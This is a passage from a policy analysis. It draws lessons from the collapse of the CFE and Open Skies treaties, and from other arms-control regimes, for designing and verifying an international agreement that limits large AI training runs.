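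A threshold in an annex can change at a single meeting, which also makes it easier to weaken. A company planning a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need to persuade only a few officials, who may not want their own country's industry to lose a year. Each increase can look harmless, but ten increases of 25 per cent would multiply the threshold by more than nine.

To guard against this, the parties could make the threshold easier to lower than to raise. A technical body might lower it by majority vote, while raising it would need every government's consent and a year's delay, so that an increase could not exempt a training run already planned. But governments would fight every reduction, knowing they might never be able to reverse it, and a threshold that turned out too low would keep small developers filling in forms for years.

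Majority voting also works poorly with two parties. Suppose the United States and China each appoint two experts, who together choose a fifth. Whenever the two sides disagree, the fifth expert decides alone, and neither government is likely to give one person that much power over its AI industry. They might accept a narrower version, in which the body can change the threshold by at most a factor of two each year and either government can veto a change within 60 days if it publishes its reasons.

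Majority voting makes more sense when an agreement has many parties. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties can adjust limits on already controlled chemicals by a two-thirds vote, provided the vote includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify.

A similar division for AI would let a technical body change the numbers but leave new categories to governments. If developers moved computation from training models to running them, this would repeat the CFE Treaty's problem. Letting the technical body decide which kinds of computation count would help the treaty adapt, but legislatures would be approving a rule without knowing how far it might reach.

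An AI agreement should also avoid fixed groups such as "the United States and its allies", and allow new members from the start. A country that hosts large data centres would then keep the same obligations if it changed its alliances. But if changes to the agreement still needed consensus, more members would mean more vetoes.

### Review and expiry

The CFE parties held review conferences every five years, in 1996, 2001 and 2006. At the rate of progress assumed here, efficiency would rise 32-fold in five years, so an AI threshold would need a review at least once a year. A fixed date can help negotiators finish. Russia was still haggling over the flank numbers about a week before the 1996 conference, yet the conference reached agreement. But annual reviews would also give each government frequent chances to reopen terms it had already accepted.

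An expiry date puts more pressure on every party. If the original CFE limits had been due to lapse in, say, 2005, NATO members would have had to weigh the situation in Moldova against losing inspections in Russia. But a treaty can also lapse because its renewal date falls during a crisis. If an agreement needs renewing every two years and each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, it has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving its first five renewals.

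Letting only the threshold expire, while declarations and inspections continue, would be safer. The treaty could halve the threshold each year unless the parties decided otherwise. Both sides would have a reason to keep negotiating, since neither could preserve a loose limit by doing nothing. But an automatic rule can be wrong. If efficiency tripled rather than doubled each year, the threshold would be too high by a factor of 3.4 after three years.

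### Keeping other disputes out

Disputes over American controls on chip exports could hold up changes to an AI agreement, as the dispute over Russian troops in Moldova held up changes to the CFE Treaty. China might refuse to accept a lower threshold until the United States sold it better chips, or the US Senate might hold up an amendment over Taiwan. The agreement could require the technical body to consider only technical evidence and forbid the parties to suspend inspections over outside disputes. A treaty cannot stop a legislature from attaching conditions to its approval, but allowing the parties to make more updates without a new ratification would give legislatures fewer chances to do so.

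But a government that promises to keep issues separate gives up leverage, and linkage did seem to achieve something in Georgia. Chip exports are also partly related to a limit on computing, since they affect how soon China could reach it. If either government will not sign without a promise on exports, the agreement should include that promise, set a date for it, name who will judge whether it has been kept, and state which obligations depend on it. The Istanbul documents set dates for Russia's withdrawals, but the two sides never agreed whether ratification depended on those withdrawals.

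## Withdrawal and its effect on the remaining parties

After talks on revising the CFE Treaty failed in June 2007, Russia suspended the treaty rather than withdrawing, and it did not leave for another 16 years. The United States left Open Skies six months after giving notice, and Russia followed 13 months later. Each time, the remaining parties had to decide how useful the treaty still was to them.

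### Russia's long exit from the CFE Treaty

A party may withdraw from the CFE Treaty on 150 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty has no clause on suspension, but Russia handled its suspension like a milder form of withdrawal and let 150 days pass between President Putin's decree of 14 July 2007 and the date the suspension took effect. Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026) reports that Russia made its return conditional on NATO members ratifying the Adapted Treaty and beginning to carry it out in good faith.

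Russia's legal case for suspending the CFE Treaty looks weak. The argument for it is that a state free to leave should be free to do something less drastic, but a state that leaves gives up its seat and its claims on the other parties, and Russia kept both. General treaty law allows suspension if every party consents, if another party has committed a material breach, or if circumstances have fundamentally changed. NATO members had not consented, and declining to ratify the Adapted Treaty did not breach the original one. NATO's enlargement was a change, but courts almost never accept changed circumstances as a justification.

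NATO members kept applying the treaty to Russia for nearly four years. In 2010 and 2011, the 30 parties and six NATO members outside the treaty held informal talks on reviving it, which failed over the conflicts in Georgia and Moldova, as Graef describes. The NATO members then stopped applying the treaty to Russia but not to the other parties. They had stronger legal grounds than Russia, because a state may suspend its obligations to another state that has wrongfully suspended its own. But they still sent their data to Belarus, Russia's close ally, and could not ensure that Belarus didn't pass it on. When Russia left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015, it asked Belarus to represent its interests there.

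Russia's formal exit took six months. Putin started the domestic procedure on 10 May 2023, the lower house unanimously approved the withdrawal six days later, and Russia gave notice on 9 June, citing NATO's enlargement, the unratified Adapted Treaty and transfers of weapons, presumably to Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry called Finland's accession to NATO and Sweden's pending membership the last straw. The parties met on 29 June for a conference the treaty required, but Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told them the decision would not change. Russia gave up very little by leaving, since NATO members had sent it no CFE data for about 12 years.

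On the day Russia's withdrawal took effect, NATO announced that its members would suspend the CFE treaty "for as long as necessary". The treaty has no suspension clause, but a major war and the departure of the state they most wanted to inspect gave them a much better case for changed circumstances than Russia had when it suspended the treaty in 2007. Poland suspended it at once, the United States after 30 days, and Germany after the full 150 days that the treaty requires for a withdrawal. Some governments said the suspension could be reversed if Russia returned to the treaty or the war in Ukraine ended, while Poland said it might withdraw.

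### The American exit from Open Skies

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal on 21 May 2020 and said that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The six-month notice period began the next day. Davis points out that this timing meant the United States would have left by 22 November, whoever won the presidential election that month.

Congress had tried to slow such a decision with a law of December 2019. It required the secretaries of state and defence to tell Congress, at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal, that leaving was in the national interest and that they had consulted the other parties. The administration did not do this, and its lawyers later argued that the requirement intruded on the president's powers. If the secretaries had told Congress on the day of Pompeo's announcement, the United States could not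 have given notice until 18 September, and would then have left on 18 March 2021, two months into Joe Biden's presidency.

Biden had condemned the withdrawal. He could have cancelled it if it had still been pending when he took office, but rejoining afterwards required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress complained in its next defence act that the withdrawal had broken US law, but the exit had taken effect six weeks earlier. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that it would not rejoin. A treaty notice period of eight months would have done more than the domestic law to keep the US in the treaty, because Biden would have had two days after his inauguration to cancel the withdrawal.

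### The dispute over the images

Most of America's allies wanted to continue the observation flights. Ten NATO members, along with Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the alliance, regretted the American decision and promised to keep implementing the treaty. The parties agreed on a full distribution of flights for 2021, in which Russia moved to Europe the missions it would have flown over the United States.

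Russia then asked the other parties to guarantee in writing that they would let it fly over all their territory, including American bases, and that they would share the images only with other parties. The first guarantee mostly repeated what the treaty already required. The second concerned the United States, which had lost its right to buy copies but had many allies who could pass them on.

On 11 December 2020 Russia proposed new data rules in the consultative commission. Eleven days later it threatened to begin withdrawing unless the other parties accepted them in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking. On 15 January 2021, ten days before a special meeting of the commission, Russia announced that it was starting its withdrawal procedure. It gave formal notice in June and left on 18 December.

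Russia was reasonably concerned that NATO governments would share treaty photographs with the United States, but the signed promise it asked for would not have dealt with this. NATO governments exchange intelligence all the time, and Russia could not check whether a Dutch officer had shown a photograph to an American colleague. The promise would have given Russia grounds for complaint if a leak came to light, but most such leaks never do. Leaks would also have done little practical harm, because American satellites already took sharper pictures. Russia may have wanted the promise mainly as proof that the Europeans would put the treaty ahead of their ally, or as a reason to leave when they refused.

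### Why one departure mattered so much

The 34 parties to Open Skies formed 561 pairs of states, and the American exit removed 33 of them, or about 6 per cent. But Russia had joined largely to observe the United States and its forces, and of these it could now see only the forces stationed in Europe. A group of 16 retired European commanders and defence ministers saw an imbalance in Russia's favour, because Russia could still photograph American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Both descriptions were accurate, so each side had reason to think the other had gained.

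Russia's exit did more damage to the remaining treaty, because most of the other parties had joined to observe Russia. They could keep the rules, the aircraft and the commission in working order, but most had few other countries to observe. Of the 32 remaining parties, 28 now belong to NATO, whose members had agreed not to fly over one another. That leaves Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine as countries they might want to observe, and the war has closed Ukraine's airspace to ordinary flights.

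The CFE Treaty lost its purpose in much the same way. It had reassured Russia by limiting the tanks of countries like France and Italy, and nearly everyone else by limiting Russian forces. Once Russia stopped accepting limits, NATO members were still limiting their own forces but got only information about Belarus and a few other states in return.

### What remains of the two treaties

Both treaties still exist in law. Of the 29 states left in the CFE Treaty, 19 had notified the others by the end of 2023 that they would suspend it. Hungary, Poland, Spain and Turkey had endorsed the suspension, but there was no public record of them giving notice. Ukraine had stopped carrying out the treaty when Russia invaded. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Moldova had announced neither suspension nor withdrawal, though Belarus suspended the treaty in 2024. Several NATO members said they would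 continue parts of the treaty with like-minded partners and hold inspections outside it to keep their inspectors in practice. These inspections take place between states that hardly need reassurance about each other.

Open Skies remains in force among its 32 parties. It is unclear whether they flew any observation missions in 2025 or 2026.

In November 2026, European governments seemed interested in bringing such measures back. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reports that European diplomats told the Financial Times their governments were ready to discuss Open Skies and limits on some missile deployments with Russia. The diplomats doubted that the talks in Abu Dhabi between Russia, Ukraine and the United States would produce a breakthrough, but they wanted a part in decisions about European security. For some of them, this may have been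 the main reason for the offer.

Russian officials have not answered that report directly, but their general statements are discouraging. On 4 December Yulia Zhdanova, who heads the Russian delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, said that reviving arms control was not an end in itself for Russia and that the West first had to give up thinking in blocs. RIA Novosti's *Запад должен преодолеть блоковое мышление, заявила Жданова* (2026) also quotes her advice that Western countries follow the example of the Soviet Union, which pulled its troops out of Central and Eastern Europe. Popov's *В РФ заявили о невозможности диалога о контроле над вооружениями с Западом* (2026) reports that the next day she ruled out any substantive talks on conventional arms until the "root causes" of the crisis were gone. According to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*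 (2026), Moscow also doubts whether the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe should help verify a future agreement.

A large Western troop withdrawal is a great deal to ask in return for resuming photographic flights, so this may be an opening position. Russia would have reasons to hesitate to rejoin even without these demands. If the United States stayed outside a revived Open Skies Treaty, the dispute over passing images to Washington would begin again. Russia would also presumably need the commission's approval, which Ukraine or Georgia could block.

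### Notice periods and a 90-day training run

A notice period gives the other parties time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for its absence. A period of 150 days was fairly generous for tanks, because no state could build and man thousands of them in that time. A training run can be much quicker. The run on 10,000 chips described earlier takes 90 days, and 100,000 chips working equally efficiently would finish it in nine.

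Suppose an AI agreement forbids this training run and a state complies until the day it leaves. The table shows how long after giving notice the state could have the finished model.

| Notice period | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 240 days | 159 days |
| Six months (184 days) | 274 days | 193 days |
| One year | 455 days | 374 days |

With the larger cluster, almost all the warning comes from the notice period. The state could also legally start training before it exits. If the agreement covers only runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the state could train the model on 10,000 chips for 28 days during the notice period, stop just short of the threshold, and finish the other 62 days of training after the exit. The model would then be ready on day 212 instead of day 240.

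A state might start the run before its exit takes effect. If it gives 150 days' notice and starts the run on day 60, the run ends on the day the state leaves. Inspectors would still have the right to visit and might well find the run, but the usual responses, such as threatening more inspections next year, would be much less effective because the state would no longer be admitting inspectors by then.

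A longer notice period helps with some of this, and a year seems a sensible minimum for an AI agreement. But it would make governments more reluctant to sign, since a state that discovered its rival cheating would have to keep complying for a year. The agreement could let a state respond to a confirmed serious breach by immediately suspending its equivalent duties, and require the full notice period in all other cases.

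### Terms for leaving an AI agreement

Some duties would have to outlast the notice period. The agreement could forbid a departing state to start any run above the threshold for 90 days after it leaves, and require monitoring of any registered run to continue until the run ends. It could also give inspectors 30 days after the exit to count the chips a final time and check the records from the notice period. A government that has left can refuse all of this, but it would be breaking a promise made for exactly this situation, and the other parties would find it easier to agree on a response.

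Some older agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency keep supplied nuclear material under inspection even after the agreement has ended. An AI agreement could likewise keep any chips a state bought under its terms open to inspection for as long as they worked, even after the state withdrew. This rule would not cover chips a state made itself, so it would restrain chip importers much more than chip makers.

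The dispute over the Open Skies images suggests that parties to an AI agreement should decide, before any of them leaves, how the data may be used. Chip registers, power readings and evaluation scores would stay sensitive after an exit, and nobody can make a rival forget them. But if the detailed records stay in the jointly guarded cluster in the inspected country, that country can cut off access when it leaves, and its former partners will have little to pass on. The agreement should still require it to preserve the records for about a year, because a government might leave to destroy evidence of a breach.

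If several states receive the same records, the inspected state could make small, harmless changes to each copy that identify its recipient. If it later saw a leaked copy, it could tell who had leaked it. Two allied intelligence services could still share a copy privately.

Agreements need separate rules for partial suspension. After Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, it kept its seat in the consultative group and, for almost four years, its access to other states' data. Under an AI agreement, a state that stopped reporting could lose its vote in the commission and its access to other parties' reports that same week. After 90 days, it would have to resume reporting or give notice that it was leaving. The remaining parties would continue to apply the agreement among themselves, but they would need a rule against passing data to the suspended state to avoid repeating the problem with Belarus.

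An agreement between only the United States and China would end if either withdrew, but either country could instead suspend one duty and keep the rest. If they disagreed about model testing, for example, they could stop exchanging test scores and keep counting chips. The agreement would have to list which duties a state may suspend separately. Otherwise each government would suspend the ones it found most burdensome and call that a proportionate response.

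### Making departure expensive

Russia lost almost nothing when it left the CFE Treaty, and the United States expected to lose little by leaving Open Skies. A state will think harder about leaving if it would lose something it values. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using American pressure to obtain a deal on "pacing", meaning slower AI development. It argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

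Salib is concerned with pressing China to sign, but the same kind of pressure could discourage it from leaving. The agreement could say that sales of advanced chips and access to rented computing end on the day a state gives notice of withdrawal. A treaty on AI would then provide a benefit that stops when the state's obligations do, which Open Skies did not.

The United States can threaten to withhold only the chips it still supplies, and it already keeps Nvidia's best chips from China. Each new restriction also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips, so the threat is likely to weaken over time. This pressure also works only against China. It would not have kept the United States in Open Skies, and China would have good reason to want similar leverage over Washington, perhaps through its rare earth exports.

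Trade pressure may also be too weak to stop a country from leaving. Suppose leaving would cost China $200 billion in lost trade, and its leaders believe it would raise their chance of a decisive lead in AI by five percentage points. Leaving is then worthwhile if they value that lead at more than $4 trillion, roughly a fifth of China's annual GDP. Leaders who thought AI would decide the balance of world power would probably value it far more.

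The American and Chinese governments also use trade to bargain over many other issues. In September 2026 they extended their trade truce by only two months past its 10 November expiry, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). The same round of talks covered the AI safety channel, the tariffs and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. If tariffs also enforced an AI agreement, a dispute about coal could weaken it, and China could not easily tell whether a new tariff was a penalty for its conduct on AI or a bargaining move on another issue.

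A narrower benefit would avoid some of these problems. Suppose the agreement let China buy 100,000 top-tier chips a year. After three years it would own 300,000, and it would lose only later deliveries if it left. If it instead rented 300,000 chips in a third country, it would lose the use of all of them on leaving. The United States could likewise pay a deposit that it would forfeit if it left first. China might reject rented computing because it would give others leverage over it, and it would certainly ask who could switch the machines off while it was still complying. A neutral host could hold that power and use it only after a formal notice of withdrawal or a confirmed breach.

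## Whether design or politics caused the collapse

Scholars and officials blame the collapse on a political settlement that Russia came to reject, badly designed rules, changes in technology, and domestic opponents of arms control. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but the distinction matters for an agreement on AI because its drafters can choose a voting rule or a notice period but not how well Washington and Beijing get along.

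### A settlement that Russia came to reject

Graef gives the fullest political explanation. States built the European treaties to confirm the military situation of the 1990s and to manage gradual change towards a security order that would include Russia. When the two sides could not agree on Russia's place in that order, the treaties mattered less to both. In *Beyond Stability*, Graef (2022) adds that Russia became less willing to accept limits on its forces as its political influence in Europe shrank.

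If politics caused the collapse, agreements between Russia and the West should have failed at about the same time even when their rules differed. The Vienna Document fits this prediction. Unlike the two treaties, it isn't legally binding, and states are supposed to reissue it at least every five years, but it has not changed substantially since 1999. Russia refused to reissue it in 2016 and again in 2021, citing NATO's policy of deterrence, and stopped sending its annual data in 2022.

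Another comparison keeps the design roughly constant and changes the politics. The 1995 Dayton peace agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, led to a regional arms control agreement modelled on the CFE Treaty. It capped the same five types of weapons in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia and what was then Yugoslavia. These countries had fought one another shortly before the agreement, yet in 2014 they took over running it from outside supervisors, seven years after Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty. They were small states that mostly wanted to join Western institutions, so outsiders had a kind of influence over them that nobody had over Russia.

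The political explanation does not easily account for nuclear treaties. The United States and Russia signed New START, which limited their long-range nuclear forces, in 2010, less than two years after the war in Georgia. They extended it in 2021, seven years after Russia annexed Crimea. The United States and the Soviet Union had also limited their missiles in 1972 without any shared vision of Europe's future. Such a vision may matter more for a treaty like the CFE, which governed where armies could be stationed in countries whose allegiance was in dispute. The political explanation is also hard to refute, since almost any withdrawal can count as evidence that relations had soured.

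### Rules that turned disputes into deadlocks

Critics of the treaties' design point to the consensus rule, the fixed Cold War groups of states, the link between ratification and the withdrawal of Russian troops from Moldova, and the ease of leaving. If these caused the collapse, better rules should have kept the parties in the treaties.

The lost Open Skies season of 2018 is the best evidence for this view. Bad relations between Russia and Georgia explain why the two countries would not fly over each other, but everyone else was grounded too because the members voted on the year's flights as a single package, which needed consensus to pass.

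The CFE Treaty's fixed groups of states are weaker evidence that design caused the collapse. Negotiators recognised the fault and corrected it in the Adapted Treaty of 1999, which never took effect because NATO members would not ratify it. The fault therefore remained for political reasons, although tying ratification to Russia's withdrawal of troops from Moldova was itself a design choice.

The consensus rule also gets more blame than it deserves. The Open Skies commission settled disputes about altitude limits over Chechnya and access to American islands under the same rule that failed to resolve the dispute over Georgia. In the Vienna Document talks, 33 of the 57 participating states eventually sponsored a package of reforms that Germany proposed in 2019. The package would have passed by simple majority, but Russia could then have ignored it. Similarly, even if the Open Skies commission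 had voted to allow flights over the Georgian border, aircraft could not have flown there without Russian air traffic control.

### Satellites and new weapons

Better satellites can't explain why the United States left Open Skies in 2020, because American satellites already took sharper pictures than the treaty allowed when the United States signed it in 1992. If satellites were the cause, well-equipped states should have lost interest in observation flights first, while states without satellites stayed. The United States did leave first, and most small European states stayed. But Russia's departure is even harder to explain this way. Sokov notes that Russia's fleet of observation satellites was dwindling in the years before the treaty took effect. Russia later paid for special aircraft with advanced sensors, and then left anyway.

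New weapons posed a different problem for the CFE Treaty. Graef describes how precision weapons let a single aircraft attack several targets in one flight, from farther away. Software could also make a weapon much more effective without changing its appearance. Two air forces with 100 aircraft each would have looked equal in a CFE declaration even if one could destroy five times as many targets in a day, and an inspector on the runway would have found both declarations accurate.

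New technology probably made both treaties less valuable and so easier to give up, but it probably didn't determine when any country left. If it had driven the collapse, one would expect Russia's main demands to have been about precision weapons. Russia did worry about them, but its six demands in June 2007 dealt mostly with NATO's ceilings, the flanks and the Baltic states. Tanks also remained relevant, as Russia showed when it sent large armoured columns into Ukraine in 2022.

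### Opponents at home

Sokov puts more weight on American politics. During the Cold War, presidents accepted limits on their own forces in exchange for limits on the other side's. In this account, presidents from George W. Bush onwards were reluctant to use their political influence to support such bargains, and some preferred no limits at all. From 2014 Congress regularly attached conditions to the money for Open Skies flights and aircraft. By 2017 the old American aircraft were breaking down so often that the United States completed only 64 per cent of its scheduled flights over Russia.

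The transfer of power in January 2021 is a test of whether domestic opinion decided the outcome, because a new president should then have changed it. The American exit from Open Skies took effect 59 days before Joe Biden's inauguration, and New START was due to expire 16 days after it. Biden extended New START almost at once but did not return to Open Skies. One difference was that rejoining Open Skies required a Senate vote, while extending New START did not. The effect of domestic opposition therefore depended partly on the treaties' own dates and procedures.

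Design explains much less about Russia's behaviour. Russian generals complained most loudly about the CFE Treaty in the mid-1990s, but Russia stayed in for another decade after the other parties relaxed the flank limits. In 2020 two leading Russian experts, Yevgeni Buzhinski and Oleg Shakirov, argued for staying in Open Skies without the United States, since only 14 per cent of Russian flights had gone over American territory. The Russian Foreign Ministry also called the treaty useful that May, but by late June the foreign minister was treating flights over the United States as the key condition of membership. The value of the flights had not changed in a month, so Sokov regards the shift as mainly political.

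Politics best explains why Russia left the CFE Treaty, and domestic opposition best explains why the United States left Open Skies. The treaties' rules mostly determined how far each dispute spread and how hard it was to reverse a decision.

### Other treaties with the same features

If design mattered most, treaties with similar rules should have similar histories. The table compares the two European treaties with five other regimes. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most states accept them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

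| Regime | Parties | Object counted | Who inspects | Decision rule | Exit term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | 30 | Five types of heavy weapons | The parties | Consensus | 150 days | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| Open Skies | 34 | None; it regulates flights | The parties | Consensus | Six months | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| INF Treaty | 2 at signature | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The parties | Both must agree | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
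| New START | 2 | Long-range nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | The parties | Both must agree | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |
| IAEA safeguards | About 190 states in the NPT | Nuclear material | The IAEA | Majority of the agency's board | Three months, to leave the NPT | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Chemical weapons and their ingredients | An international body | Usually two thirds of the executive council | 90 days | In force; states had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 |
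| Comprehensive test ban | 187 signatories | Nuclear explosions | A sensor network, plus inspectors once in force | 30 of 51 council members, to approve an inspection | Six months | Not in force, but the sensors operate |

Easy exit terms probably don't explain why treaties collapse. The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention have some of the shortest notice periods in the table, yet both have lasted well. What a state would lose by leaving probably matters more than how much notice it must give.

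The INF Treaty achieved most of its results in its first three years, when the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. It ended after the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. Sokov sees the same pattern as in Open Skies, with Washington demanding an admission and Russia making an offer too late. Russia offered to display the missile, but the United States and NATO refused to attend. They had some reason to refuse, because a display would not have shown how far the missile could fly.

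### New START after its expiry

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the parties used it in 2021. Before the pandemic, each side made up to 18 inspection visits a year, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes as a way to understand and validate the data they exchanged. President Putin ended inspectors' access in 2023, and some critics then called the treaty a "zombie". *After New START* (2026) notes that American officials still judged Russia below the limits until the treaty ended.

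In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to the offer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was being "grossly violated", DW reported, and he asked for a new one. The next day an American official, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", according to RFE/RL. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia was respecting the limits for now.

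No replacement has followed. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, by the figures in the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

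The design of New START fixed the date on which it had to end, but nothing in it prevented the two governments from continuing the limits informally, as Russia had proposed. The limits also apparently held without inspections for the treaty's last three years, which weakens the case that inspections keep the numbers down. This may be because neither country wanted to pay for many more weapons. An AI developer racing a rival would be under much more pressure to exceed a limit once inspections stopped.

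### Baker's study of nuclear verification

Baker (2023) asked in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* whether an AI agreement would be harder to verify than the nuclear ones. Baker, who did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, compared the methods, records and negotiations of non-proliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits and test bans.

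In each group, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors failed. Early IAEA safeguards concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Iraq nearly built a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting. After the discovery in 1991, the agency began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. It also negotiated additional protocols, which let inspectors investigate undeclared places. Changes that a majority could adopt came quickly, while those that each legislature had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere.

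This made Baker cautiously optimistic about agreements on AI, but only those covering training on large numbers of specialised chips. Baker expected the foreseeable problems to be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed, provided that governments prepared. They would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and they would need to start with an incomplete system that had enough legal authority to expand when politics allowed.

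The perfect record is weak evidence of reliable detection because there were few serious attempts to cheat. A system that detects only half of all attempts would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The record also excludes undiscovered violations. Even with the stronger powers, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of 132 states for undeclared nuclear activity in 2021.

Several of the precedents have since weakened. New START is no longer in force, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in November 2023. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought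 more strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, though it reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

Baker argues that states might hesitate to declare where their data centres are, but that nearly all of them had accepted the same risk for nuclear plants. A government can now reply that two states have bombed such plants. But large data centres are easy to find from space, so a list of them would help an attacker only a little. The location of a small or hidden military site would be more sensitive.

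Since 2023, researchers have worked out chip monitoring in more detail, but much of the technology was still unbuilt or untested in 2025. AI has also moved up the political agenda, and the United States and China now have a dialogue about it. That dialogue does not yet verify anything, but it could become the incomplete first system that Baker recommended.

### What seven cases can show

In four of the seven regimes in the comparison table, the accused state could block a decision against it, and all four have ended or lost their most important parties. The other three decide by majority and still operate. If the voting rules had nothing to do with the outcomes, chance would produce a split this clean in only one of 35 possible arrangements. This pattern alone is not enough reason for drafters of AI agreements to adopt majority voting and worry less about everything else.

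But the United States and Russia kept a veto where their own most important forces were at stake, which is also where they were most likely to withdraw. By contrast, NPT safeguards mainly bind states without nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons that most armies no longer wanted much. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) concludes from the history that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which is a bad sign for agreements on advanced AI under any voting rule.

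The four failures also involve the same two powers, mostly in the same 20 years, so they are closer to one case than to four separate cases. And the pattern depends on which treaties are in the table. Including START I, the predecessor of New START, would add an exception, because it also gave both sides a veto and relied on mutual inspection, but it ran its full 15 years.

Choosing to study the CFE and Open Skies treaties because they collapsed has a similar drawback, since a feature they shared, such as a consensus rule, may be just as common among treaties that lasted. Baker's study is skewed in the opposite direction, because it focuses on whether inspectors could catch cheating and sets aside most other reasons a treaty might fail.

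### Features that bought time

With so few cases, the best evidence comes from moments when a state was close to leaving a treaty or openly breaking its rules. A design feature plausibly delayed a collapse if it gave the other members something to offer that state, and the state stayed.

The flank document of 1996 passes this test, because Russia was already over its limits and then carried out the CFE Treaty for another 11 years. The extension clause in New START also passes, because it preserved the limits for five years when a new treaty had no chance. The Open Skies commission's 2004 decision on flight distances is a smaller example. The IAEA's reserve powers are a less certain example. Nobody was about to leave the NPT over Iraq, but the agency might have lost much of its credibility if it had needed a new treaty before taking a soil sample. In each case the parties or the agency could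 adapt the arrangement without starting again.

Other features seem to have accompanied survival without causing it. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status makes little difference to success, which fits the fact that the non-binding Vienna Document also ran into trouble. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told the Council on Foreign Relations that every American nuclear arms control treaty has had a consultative commission. A commission may well be essential, but since all of these treaties had one, it can't explain why some lasted longer than others.

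The number of parties is harder to classify. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control is easier when fewer states have to agree, but the regimes in the table with the most members have lasted best. These can both be true, because two states can reach an agreement more easily than 190 can, but either of the two can then end it alone. International inspectors are also hard to classify. The longest-lasting regimes use them, but no episode here shows them keeping a great power in a treaty it wanted to leave.

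### Durability and success

Lamberth and Scharre place arms control agreements on a spectrum of success and note that even the Chemical Weapons Convention has had violators. It helps to judge what an agreement achieved separately from how long it lasted. An agreement is durable if its main parties meet its central obligations until the danger has passed or another agreement replaces it. START I was durable by this standard because New START replaced it, after a gap of about 14 months.

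The CFE Treaty was successful but not durable. Its parties carried out most of the required destruction in the 1990s, and Russia could not get the scrapped tanks back by leaving, which is why Graef can call the treaty a great success in an account of its collapse. But a large offensive in Europe was still a danger when Russia stopped accepting inspections in 2007.

Open Skies left less behind than CFE because its flights produced information, which goes out of date. A photograph from 2014 could not show Ukraine what was across the border in 2022. A limit on AI training would have the same weakness unless it also removed chips, because a state that withdrew could start a prohibited training run the next day on the machines it already had.

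## Checking a draft AI treaty against these failures

The fullest published draft of an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which sets out 15 articles with a commentary on each. All four authors work at MIRI. A version by Scher and colleagues also appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, an AI safety conference. No government has adopted the draft.

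The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would forbid anyone to build such a system or to take steps that bring one materially closer, and the ban could last for decades. People could keep using existing models. The draft presents its numbers as best guesses and leaves many details to unwritten annexes. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that there are now rival plans, including one from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

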